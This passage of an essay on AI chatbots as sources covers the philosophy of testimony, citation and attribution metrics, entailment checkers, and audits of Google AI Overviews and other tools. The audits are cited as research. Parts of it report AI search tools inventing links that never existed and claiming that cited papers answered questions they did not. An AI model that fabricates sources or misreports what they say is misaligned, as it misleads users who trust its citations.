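On the inheritance view, the hearer takes over the evidence that justifies the speaker's belief. A model without beliefs has no such evidence to pass on, so the user would have to inherit it from the clerk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that challenges this view and closely resembles retrieval. Two detectives each tell you that there was exactly one thief, but one has evidence against Steph and the other against Seth. You seem justified in believing that there was one thief, although the evidence you supposedly inherit implicates two different people. Similarly, a user can reasonably conclude from the newspaper and the archive that the bridge opened in the 1930s, even though the reporter and the clerk disagree about the year.

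### What kind of source a chatbot is

Most philosophers who have written on chatbots had in mind systems that answer from memory. Citations affect each of their positions differently.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes a category between testimony and instrument reading for beliefs from chatbots, which he calls "technology-based" because the source isn't human but the content comes in ordinary language. Theories of testimony generally assume a speaker who has intentions, answers to norms and can be trusted. Theories of instruments can explain what we learn from a green light on a charger, but they deal with the reliability of the light and of our eyes, not with statements in a language.

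Freiman also argues that a chatbot does not deliver the joint testimony of everyone whose text it was trained on, because those people never intended to testify. Retrieval weakens this point, since the clerk did intend to record the opening and the citation identifies the record. A user who reads the record can form a belief based on the clerk's testimony, while someone who reads only the model's sentence has a technology-based belief about what the clerk wrote.

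Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, think even the term "quasi-testimony" gives generated text too much credit, since testimony makes sense only among people who can sanction one another for abusing trust. Citations do lead back to people who face such sanctions, such as a reporter whose newspaper can make them print a correction. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, by contrast, defends a concept of testimony that doesn't require a human speaker.

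In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) finds that the usual ways for a reader to check a claim fail when the claim comes from a chatbot. The examples come from 2023 chatbots that did not look anything up, so it is unclear which of these checks still fail when a chatbot cites sources.

| Check | Why it fails for a chatbot without sources | What a citation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The system has no concern for truth, so it can't be an authority | The council archive can be one |
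| Style | The prose sounds expert whether or not it is right | Nothing |
| Plausible content | This rules out only absurd answers | Little: 1931 and 1934 are both plausible |
| Calibration (testing it on what you know) | Good answers on one topic say little about the next | Little: the next question brings different documents |
| Sampling several sources | Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one | The user can compare the sources, if they are independent |

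As a calibration test, Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a topic in the philosophy of science. It often answered well, but then wrote confident nonsense about a closely related thesis that few papers discuss. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did. Magnus also wonders why anyone who consults ordinary sources as well would bother with the chatbot. With retrieval, one reason is that the chatbot found those sources.

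The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) objects to people publishing generated text as if they had written it. It argues that no mind stands behind the text, nobody stakes a reputation on it, and readers can't ask the author what else was considered. It also complains that such text is made up of unsourced summaries of what everyone supposedly thinks. Citations don't put a mind behind the text, but they at least partly meet the complaint about sources. If Carol and Bob both accuse Alice, and both are relying on Eve, listeners should be able to find that out. Similarly, a user with links to the blog post and the newspaper article can find out that the blogger copied the reporter.

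Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, classifies beliefs by what the user does, not by what the chatbot is. Someone who takes the output at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier. Someone who interprets the output, and may end up believing something else, regards it as an instrument. An instrument needs to be stable but not accurate. You can get the right time from a clock that is always ten minutes fast if you know that it is. Similarly, a user who has noticed that a search product draws on newspapers more than archives could read "1931" as "1931, according to some newspaper".

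For output taken at face value, Iizuka offers a simple model. The chatbot is right with probability $a$, and the user correctly sorts true claims from false ones with probability $b$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a claim is true, given that the user believes it, is

$$P(T \mid B) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$, the result is about 0.93, so a careful user can get good beliefs from a poor source. With $b = 0.5$, the user is guessing and the result is 0.6, no better than the chatbot. A citation can raise $b$ if the user follows it to a page that exposes the mistake, but not if the page contains the same mistake, as the newspaper article does. Iizuka stresses that nobody yet knew how well people could filter out chatbots' falsehoods, since these may lack the signs that reveal human ones.

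In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) argues that inventing new categories does little to answer the questions people have about AI. Bell would treat an AI as a human testifier unless it clearly differs from one in a way that matters to the question. A conclusion about human testifiers carries over to an AI if the AI has features like the ones that produce the relevant result in humans, and no known difference undermines the comparison. For example, laypeople choosing between two experts look at track records, biases and agreement with other experts. All of these have counterparts in AI systems, so the same approach should work there.

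Bell treats the accessibility of information to an AI's algorithm as the counterpart of a person's possession of evidence. Passages in a prompt fit this description well, so the approach should help a user decide how far to rely on a cited answer. It helps much less in deciding whether the model vouches for the answer, because on many theories vouching depends on sincerity and intentional states, which Bell lists among the differences between people and AI.

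### From courier to literature review

These positions also don't show how much a system can do to its sources and still be only a relay. Human go-betweens vary widely in how much they do to what they pass on. A courier who delivers a copy of the clerk's entry in a sealed envelope adds nothing to it and doesn't need to be able to read it.

An interpreter has to choose words. If the clerk wrote in another language, the interpreter might translate "completed" as "opened" and shift the year without noticing. Iizuka reports a similar problem with ChatGPT, which often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing. The interpreter still vouches only for the translation, not for the year. Likewise, models paraphrase constantly, but this alone doesn't stop them from being relays.

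A reference librarian chooses which documents the reader sees but doesn't change their wording. If she hands over only the newspaper and the blog post, the reader will believe the 1931 date, even though she has said nothing about the bridge and has implied at most that the documents are worth reading. A retrieval system selects documents in the same way before the model starts writing, and a search agent does so repeatedly.

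An encyclopedia editor who combines sources has to decide what to do when they conflict. The editor can report both dates for a bridge's opening, as in "the newspaper gives 1931, the archive 1934." But an editor who writes only that the bridge opened in 1934 has chosen the archive over the newspaper, a decision that neither the clerk nor the reporter made. The clerk vouched for the date but did not claim to be more reliable than the reporter. The editor is then no longer just relaying a source, and neither is a retrieving model that gets conflicting passages and gives an unqualified answer.

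The model has not necessarily done what a good editor does. The 2020 formula also settled the conflict in favor of 1931, but only by how well each passage matched the question. Such a system does more than relay what its sources say, but it lacks the historian's reasons for choosing between them.

A literature review also contains conclusions that appear in none of its sources. Some bioethicists have suggested leaving the more routine parts of writing one to language models. Magnus objects that a review has to cite actual publications, which means consulting them, and that a system trained on academic prose merely produces more prose of that kind. Retrieval removes much of that objection, but it doesn't settle who vouches for the inferences. If a model reads the archive entry and the harbor log and writes that the town had no crossing for two years, it can cite both documents accurately.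 But neither the clerk nor the harbor master vouched for the two-year gap, so unless the model or a person does, nobody has asserted it.

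## Attributability, evidential support and truth as three standards

The archive entry and the harbor log may support the claim of a two-year gap between the ferry and the bridge even if nobody vouches for it. The first premise of the argument for evidence-based assertion requires such support, but "support" is ambiguous. It can mean that the passages state or imply the claim, which makes the claim attributable to them, or that they make the claim more probable, which is evidential support. Neither guarantees that the claim is true. The newspaper article states that the footbridge opened in 1931 and makes that year somewhat more probable, but the bridge opened in 1934.

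### Attributability

The usual definition of attributability comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021), which calls the standard Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Along with a claim $s$, the system must supply a set $P$ of parts of some body of documents, such as a few paragraphs from Wikipedia. The claim is attributable to $P$ if and only if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to $P$, $s$" with a chosen level of confidence.

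The test applies to what the claim means in context, so "It opened in 1931" first has to be read as "The Marren footbridge opened in 1931". The result also depends on when the answer is given. "It opened more than ninety years ago" is attributable to the newspaper article in 2026 but would not have been in 2020.

Rashkin and colleagues had human judges apply the test in two steps. The judges first decided whether they could understand the answer without seeing the source, because people who can see the source tend to forgive gaps in the answer. Then they decided whether the source supported all the information in the answer. An answer failed if it had misleading wording, missing context or even a slightly changed detail.

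A claim can pass without being stated in the source, but such claims are harder to judge. In one of the paper's examples, the source gives the running times of three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. A judge has to add the times, know which films make up the trilogy, and assume all three times are for the theatrical versions. The two-year gap is similar, since a reader has to subtract one date from the other and assume nobody ran another boat.

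Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures and avoid judging whether claims are factual, so "1931" meets their definition if the model cites the newspaper.

Human judges are slow and expensive. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the test in a benchmark called ALCE, and the citation scores that researchers use today go back to it. Let $\phi(a, b)$ be the output of a model that returns 1 if text $b$ follows from text $a$, and 0 otherwise. For a statement $s_i$ that cites the passages $C_i$, citation recall is

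$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \;\text{ if }\; C_i \neq \varnothing \;\text{ and }\; \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1, \;\text{ otherwise } 0$$

where "concat" means that the program joins all the cited passages into one text. Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the others support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1$$

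A citation gets a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The benchmark averages recall over all statements in an answer and precision over all citations.

Suppose the model writes that the bridge opened in 1931 and cites the newspaper article, the blog post and a page about the town's fish market. Recall is 1. Precision is 1 for the article, 1 for the blog post and 0 for the fish market page, for an average of two thirds. The blog post scores 1 even though the blogger copied the article. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalize redundant citations, because human writers also cite several sources to make a claim more credible.

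They acknowledge that the formula overlooks partial support. Take the sentence "The last ferry ran in 1932 and the bridge opened in 1934", with citations to the harbor log, the archive entry and a town guide that gives both dates. Neither the log nor the archive entry supports the whole sentence alone, and the guide supports it without them, so both count as irrelevant. The model would score higher if it cited only the guide, although the guide's writer probably took the dates from those two records.

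### Evidential support

The standard measure of how strongly a source supports a claim is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable it is that the source says this if it is true with how probable that is if it is false. With $S(p)$ for "the source says that $p$", it is

$$LR = \frac{P(S(p) \mid p)}{P(S(p) \mid \neg p)}$$

The odds that the claim is true after reading the source equal the odds before reading it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 means the source supports the claim, a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim.

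Suppose the newspaper would print 1931 with a probability of 0.6 if the bridge opened that year and 0.1 if it opened in another year. The newspaper's ratio is then 6, compared with 18 for the clerk's entry in the earlier example. If the odds of 1931 were 1 to 9 beforehand, they are now 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The claim that the bridge opened in 1931 is fully attributable to the article and has gained a lot of support from it, but is still more likely to be false than true.

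*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) calculates the ratio for a game in which a reporter tells a model the color of a chip drawn from one of two urns. If the reporter is truthful with probability $q$, the report can multiply the odds by at most $q/(1-q)$, even if the color itself would identify the urn. A reporter who is truthful 80% of the time can raise the odds at most fourfold, and one who is truthful half the time cannot change them.

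A source that is right half the time gives stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. With four options and a source that is right with probability $r$, the ratio in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) is $3r/(1-r)$, because the source's errors are spread over three wrong options. A source that is right half the time then has a ratio of 3, and the ratio falls to 1 only when $r$ is 25%. When the experimenters told two open models, Qwen and Gemma, that the source of a hint was right 25% of the time or less, both still moved toward the hinted answer on average. A bridge could have opened in any of dozens of years, so even a mediocre source can give real support for a particular year, unless its errors tend to fall on that year.

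### Truth

The claim that a bridge opened in 1934 is true if and only if the bridge opened in 1934, regardless of what any document contains. Fact-checkers cannot observe the opening, so they compare the claim with documents.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies written by language models into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. They needed units this small because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. With $A_y$ for the atomic facts in an answer $y$ and $C$ for the knowledge source, the score of that answer is

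$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

With Wikipedia as $C$, ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, a product that searches the web, scored 71.5%.

Min and colleagues state that they measure agreement with a source that users consider trustworthy, not with "a single global truth". They assume that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions fit biographies and Wikipedia fairly well, though not perfectly. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from Perplexity that had been marked as unsupported, and found one where Wikipedia was inconsistent and partly wrong about a film producer's awards. In another seven, the judges had usually marked the fact as unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention it where they expected it. A true claim would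 therefore count as an error if Wikipedia had left it out.

Another method, SAFE, checks facts against the web instead of Wikipedia. As *SAGE* (2025) describes it, a model splits the answer into facts, searches Google for each, and reasons about the results. *FactAlign* (2024) reran the procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. Its count of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its count of unsupported facts at 0.82. So the verdicts don't depend much on which of these two collections the checker uses. But two collections can also agree because they contain the same mistake, as the newspaper and the blog do.

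If a fact-checker's search finds only those two, it will mark 1931 as supported and 1934 as refuted. If it also finds the archive entry, the verdict depends on the checker's rules. *ElementCheck* (2026) labels a claim with evidence on both sides "not enough evidence". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a separate label for conflicting evidence and forbids settling a conflict by counting repeated or copied passages. The separate label is more useful to readers, who would otherwise not learn that somebody had recorded another date.

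### How the standards come apart

Each standard can fail while the others hold. The table adds three invented sources: a junk website that fills gaps in its pages with random years, a spring 1934 council order for bunting to decorate the new footbridge, and the harbor log, used here as a clue to the opening year.

| Claim and cited source | Attributable? | Gives support? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
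| 1934, archive entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1931, newspaper article | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1934, junk website that happens to show 1934 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1931, junk website that happens to show 1931 | Yes | No | No |
| 1934, council order for bunting | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1932, harbor log of the last ferry | No | Yes | No |
| 1934, newspaper article | No | No | Yes |
| 1931, archive entry | No | No | No |

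The junk website would be just as likely to show 1934 if the bridge had opened in another year, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The order for bunting doesn't state when the bridge opened, and the work might have overrun into 1935. But towns don't often buy bunting for a bridge that is years from completion, so the order's ratio is above 1.

Someone who only checks citations can't tell the first four rows apart. If a model correctly answers 1934 but cites the newspaper, a reader who follows the link will probably conclude that the answer is wrong.

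### How entailment checkers work and where they err

Automated citation scores depend on the function $\phi$, called an entailment checker. Developers train it on pairs of texts that people have labeled according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a new pair, the model gives each label a probability, and a program turns these into a verdict. Gao and colleagues used a checker with 11 billion parameters. Newer systems often prompt a general language model to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

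An automatic scorer that works well on one kind of answer may fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight such scorers with human judgments. They measured how often a scorer ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short claims but 0.53 on a set of long answers, where a simpler measure of text similarity scored 0.91. A language model used as a judge avoided such large drops, but it cost about a hundred times as much and wasn't always the best.

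Lost hedges are a common source of error, as when the clerk writes that the bridge "probably" opened in 1934 and the model leaves out "probably". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reword scientific and medical sentences. Depending on the model, between 30% and 49% of the rewordings expressed a different degree of certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Checking procedures can hide the change. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model that splits an answer into claims to leave out hedges, so "may have opened" and "opened" become the same claim before checking begins. Similarity scores don't reveal the change either. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that the vector for a confident sentence was about as close to hedged versions of it as to an equally confident paraphrase.

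Other errors come from taking snippets out of context. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 300 wrong verdicts by GPT-3.5. About two thirds came from missing a detail or failing to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the human judges had seen the whole web page, while the model had seen only an extract. If a page contains the sentence "Many people wrongly believe that the bridge opened in 1931", a snippet that starts at "the bridge" would seem to support the wrong year.

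A checker that reads one passage at a time has trouble with claims that need two sources. Neither the archive entry nor the harbor log alone implies the two-year gap, so such a checker would reject the claim against each of them. Joining the passages, as ALCE does, solves this, but the checker still has to do the subtraction. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) reports that the standard test sets contain few claims that require combining sentences or reasoning with numbers, so a checker can score well on them without being good at either. Dates are a weak point even in simple cases. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a checker may accept two sentences on the same topic as matching even though their dates differ, which is the mistake that matters for the footbridge.

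Checkers can also be too strict. *Peerify* (2026) tested them on claims from peer reviews of scientific papers. In 83 of 150 errors, the checker had found the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage didn't repeat a fine detail word for word. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that made 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed. It had the complete evidence in 56 of these cases. Its most common error was declining to give a verdict when it should have given one.

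People sometimes disagree about what counts as support. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) had human annotators recheck 1,749 labeled examples, and they found 6.7% mislabeled and another 9.1% ambiguous. Some disagreements between checkers and people are therefore not checker errors.

### Conformal evidence sets

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, distinguish three outcomes for a claim. The retrieved passages may support it, refute it, or leave it ungrounded, meaning that it could be true but the passages don't establish it. Their method collects supporting and refuting passages in separate sets and limits how often each set misses all the relevant evidence.

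The method starts with a calibration set of a few thousand claims for which people have marked the supporting and refuting passages. An entailment checker estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim, and the method subtracts that probability from 1 to get a score, so a low score means strong support. For each calibration claim, the method keeps the lowest score among the passages marked as supporting it. It then sorts these scores and picks a threshold. For example, with 99 claims and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new claim, any passage that scores at or below the threshold goes into the support set. The method builds the refutation set the same way.

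This works because the best supporting passage for a new claim is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99 known ones. It has a 90% chance of ranking 90th or better, in which case it makes the threshold. With $\hat{E}^+$ for the support set and $E^+$ for the passages that really support the claim,

$$P(\hat{E}^+ \cap E^+ \neq \varnothing) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The chance that both sets contain at least one correct passage is at least $1 - 2\alpha$, if correct passages exist on both sides.

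The guarantee holds even with a poor checker, provided that new claims resemble (technically, are exchangeable with) the calibration claims and that the search has found a supporting passage. But a poor checker leads to a looser threshold and more wrong passages in the set. On VitaminC, which pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph, a passage needed a support probability of only about 8% to enter the support set. The sets included a correct passage for 92% of the claims, as intended, but on average fewer than half of the passages in a set were correct.

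The method sorts claims into supported and refuted afterwards, and this step has no guarantee. If only one set contains passages, the claim gets that set's label. If both do, it gets the label of the set with the highest-scoring passage. If both are empty, the method abstains. For the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, the newspaper article and the blog post would go into the support set and the archive entry into the refutation set. Because the method uses the highest score instead of a sum, the blogger's copy doesn't count as extra support, whereas it did in the 2020 formula. However, the score reflects how clearly a passage states the year, so a plainly written newspaper article could still outscore a terse entry in a register.

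On FEVER, with thresholds calibrated on FEVER itself, the support sets included a correct passage for only 83% of the claims instead of 90%, and the verdicts were right 80% of the time. Jenkins and Cardei also tried the method on live retrieval, with 60 questions that produced 194 claims. The search found no supporting passage for 176 of them, so the guarantee didn't apply. The method still labeled more than half of these as supported, and it never abstained on the 142 claims that had no evidence either way. The method can give a human reviewer a short list that probably contains something relevant, but the checker and the search limit how accurate its verdicts can be.

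### Attributability as a design target

Developers have good reasons to aim for attributability. A reader who has the cited page can check whether it supports the claim without knowing anything else about bridges, whereas nobody can reward a model for being right about a question nobody has settled. Attributability also makes mistakes easier to trace, because a user who learns that 1931 is wrong knows to distrust the newspaper from then on. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds that users must be able to check the link between claim and source in the time they have. A later section covers how often deployed systems' citations support their claims and how often readers check them.

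The main objection is that this target rewards a model for accurately repeating a source's errors. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the cited document is false. A model that writes 1931 and cites the newspaper scores as well as one that writes 1934 and cites the archive. Gao and colleagues tested the extreme case of a system that copies the top search result and cites it, which earned almost perfect citation scores. The target could even favor the error. If the clerk wrote something like "Ftbr. op. May '34", a checker might fail to match it to a full sentence, and training would then push the model toward the newspaper.

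The objection succeeds against using attributability as the only target, but proponents of attributability never intended that. Rashkin and colleagues meant it to be used alongside measures of source quality, and ALCE scores the correctness of answers separately. The copying system's shorter variant, which used only two sentences of the top result, scored poorly on correctness because it left out too much of the answer. But scoring correctness this way requires a reference answer, and most questions users ask don't have one.

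Developers can also build source quality into the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards a model according to whether retrieved documents contradict its answer, and the instructions for preparing its data require the judge to consider whether each search result is trustworthy. This comes closer to rewarding evidential support, but the judge then has to estimate how reliable each source is, which is hard.

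A strict attributability rule would also rule out some good reasoning. A model that finds only the order for bunting can't cite it for the unqualified claim that the bridge opened in 1934. But it can write that the council ordered bunting for the bridge in the spring of 1934, so the bridge probably opened that year. The statement about the bunting is attributable to the order, while the opening date is the model's own inference, marked as such by "probably".

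## Whether cited pages bear out the claims and whether readers check

Outsiders can test whether the pages a working product cites support its claims, because the product shows both the claims and the links. One large test covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. Google reports that more than two billion people see them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that 11.0% of the claims in these summaries had no support in the cited pages.

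### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

For 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers' software submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and for 64.7% of those that began with a question word. The software saved each Overview and the text of the pages it cited, usually about eight.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split each Overview into atomic claims, much as FActScore does with biographies, and rewrote each claim to make sense on its own. The model compared the claims with the full text of all the cited pages and gave each of 98,020 claims one of five labels.

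| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim itself | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Something broader that supports it | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
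| Incorrect | Something that contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a page describes a loop around it without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

The 11.0% consists of the last three labels. In 4.1% of cases, the claim conflicted with a cited page or the pages conflicted with each other. In 7.0%, the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the claim.

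Two people checked samples of the model's work. Of 1,379 claims the model extracted, only 24 were faulty, but it missed 273 other facts in the same Overviews. The reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 labels and found the other two too generous.

The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites such as Reddit and YouTube, although Overviews often cite them, so a claim that came from a YouTube video would count as omitted. Xu and colleagues calculated that if the missing pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the Overviews that cite such sites, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The 5.3% figure is probably too low, because if one cited page contradicts a claim and a video supports it, the label should change from "incorrect" to "ambiguous", which still counts against the Overview. Treating only the omitted claims as supported gives about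 6.7%.

Some pages had also changed by the time the software read them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because people were asking about the weather and the forecast pages had since changed. The 11.0% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit for this set of queries, half of which were about sports.

The method is also lenient in that a claim passes if any page cited in the Overview supports it, even if the link next to the sentence leads to a different page. A reader who follows that link may find no support for the claim.

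Unsupported claims were concentrated in some Overviews. The average Overview contained about 13 claims, and 41.9% of Overviews had no unsupported claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only 22% of Overviews with 13 claims would have none. In 205 Overviews, fewer than half the claims had support. A reader can't tell whether an Overview's claims are supported without opening the cited pages.

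Xu and colleagues also report that source quality and claim fidelity are largely independent, although they give no correlation. If they are right, an Overview that cites the council archive is about as likely to misreport its source as one that cites a blog. Google could then choose better sources without making its summaries more faithful to them.

### Harder questions

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, health was the best category, with 94.8% of claims supported. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues reported a much worse result for the same product in *Does the Citation Matter?* They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In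 one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

The questions probably explain part of the difference. The earlier audit covered only 74 health Overviews, all for trending searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation. The checking also differed. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages cited for it, using a small classifier that agreed with human coders 81% of the time. The classifier was usually too strict, so they corrected the estimate upward to 56.7%.

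Google's Overviews also lacked sources more often for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, where 17.6% cited nothing, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

The health audit also graded the Overviews, which people use every day, for accuracy against the physicians' criteria. They earned 54.2% of the available points, and their accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported their statements.

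### Links that lead nowhere

A reader can't check a claim if the link is dead or the page never existed. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 report in Columbia Journalism Review, found this problem among others. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave excerpts to eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini. They asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

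The tools rarely declined to answer when they couldn't identify the article. They invented links or cited copies on other sites instead of the original, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. The eight tools are now well out of date. The test also measured whether a tool could find the source of a quotation, which is a different skill from reporting what a source contains.

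Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classified a dead link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy of the page from any date. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of links were dead, and between 3% and 13% of links had apparently never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of the pages classified as hallucinated may have been real.

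The split between the two kinds of dead link gives a clue to where the links came from. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had archived copies, which is what one would expect from a system that searches a slightly outdated index. Four other OpenAI models, which had web search, produced no such links. Every one of their dead links lacked an archived copy, so these models may have composed addresses that looked plausible instead of copying them from search results. (The samples were small, at 300 to 400 links per model.)

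Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests links, and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, also ran the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged as broken.

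A working link does not show that the cited paper supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models on unsolved biomedical questions and examined 4,649 citations to papers that exist, all of which would have passed a software link check. Only 37.4% of these papers fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and the rest were the wrong papers.

### Models released since the summer of 2026

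Newer models still overstate what their sources contain. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6-Astra, to judge whether anyone had already studied a research question. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which Zyskind removed from the search results, so the correct answer to those questions was no.

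GPT-6-Sol was asked whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. It answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper on simulating people's privacy choices, but that paper examined other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. When Zyskind gave the model the paper's full text and asked about it separately, it answered that several key parts differed from the question.

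This was typical. In answers to the 40 questions, the models claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or came within one element of doing so, and 34 of these claims were wrong. In separate checks of the papers, the models rejected 31 of the 34. On another set of questions, which Zyskind made by altering published ones, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

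The figure of 34 in 43 covers one kind of claim on questions where a near match was unlikely, so it is not a general error rate. But it shows that a model can misdescribe a paper in its answer even when it can describe that paper correctly if asked. A developer could therefore catch many of these errors by having the model check each cited source before the user sees the answer.

Models can add unsupported claims even when they don't have to search. The company Vectara ranks models by how often they do this when summarizing a document in the prompt. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that in the results for October 22, 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%.

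It is hard to tell how much systems have improved. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that sources failed to support about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search. That figure is not directly comparable with the 11.0% for AI Overviews, because Wu and colleagues asked medical questions, and on health questions sources failed to support more than 30% of the newer system's claims.

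### How often readers open a source

Even an accurate citation gives readers direct evidence only if they open it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a link in the AI summary in 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

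The 1% is approximate. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, so it missed clicks on later ones. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary. The difference between 8% and 15% may not be due entirely to the summaries, because they tend to appear for longer queries and questions, after which people may click less anyway.

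Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with that weakness by running an experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the US to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space, and hardly anyone noticed. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search and clicked on nothing outside Google in 72% of searches. For people who didn't see it, the figures were 0.61 and 54%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no Overview, which suggests that the Overviews caused the difference.

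In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an Overview, people opened a cited page about three times per hundred such searches, which is higher than Pew's figure but still very low.

These figures measure clicks, and the share of readers who check whether a source supports the claim must be lower. Readers who open no source can't have checked it, and some who do open one only want to read more about the subject and never compare the page with the summary. Not checking may be reasonable when a reader already knows roughly what the answer should be, or when little depends on it, as with idle curiosity about the age of a footbridge.

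### Whether citations raise trust by themselves

Readers who seldom open citations may still trust an answer more because it has them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked a website ten questions of their own and received short GPT-4 answers with no citations, one citation or five. The links matched the answer for some participants, while others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

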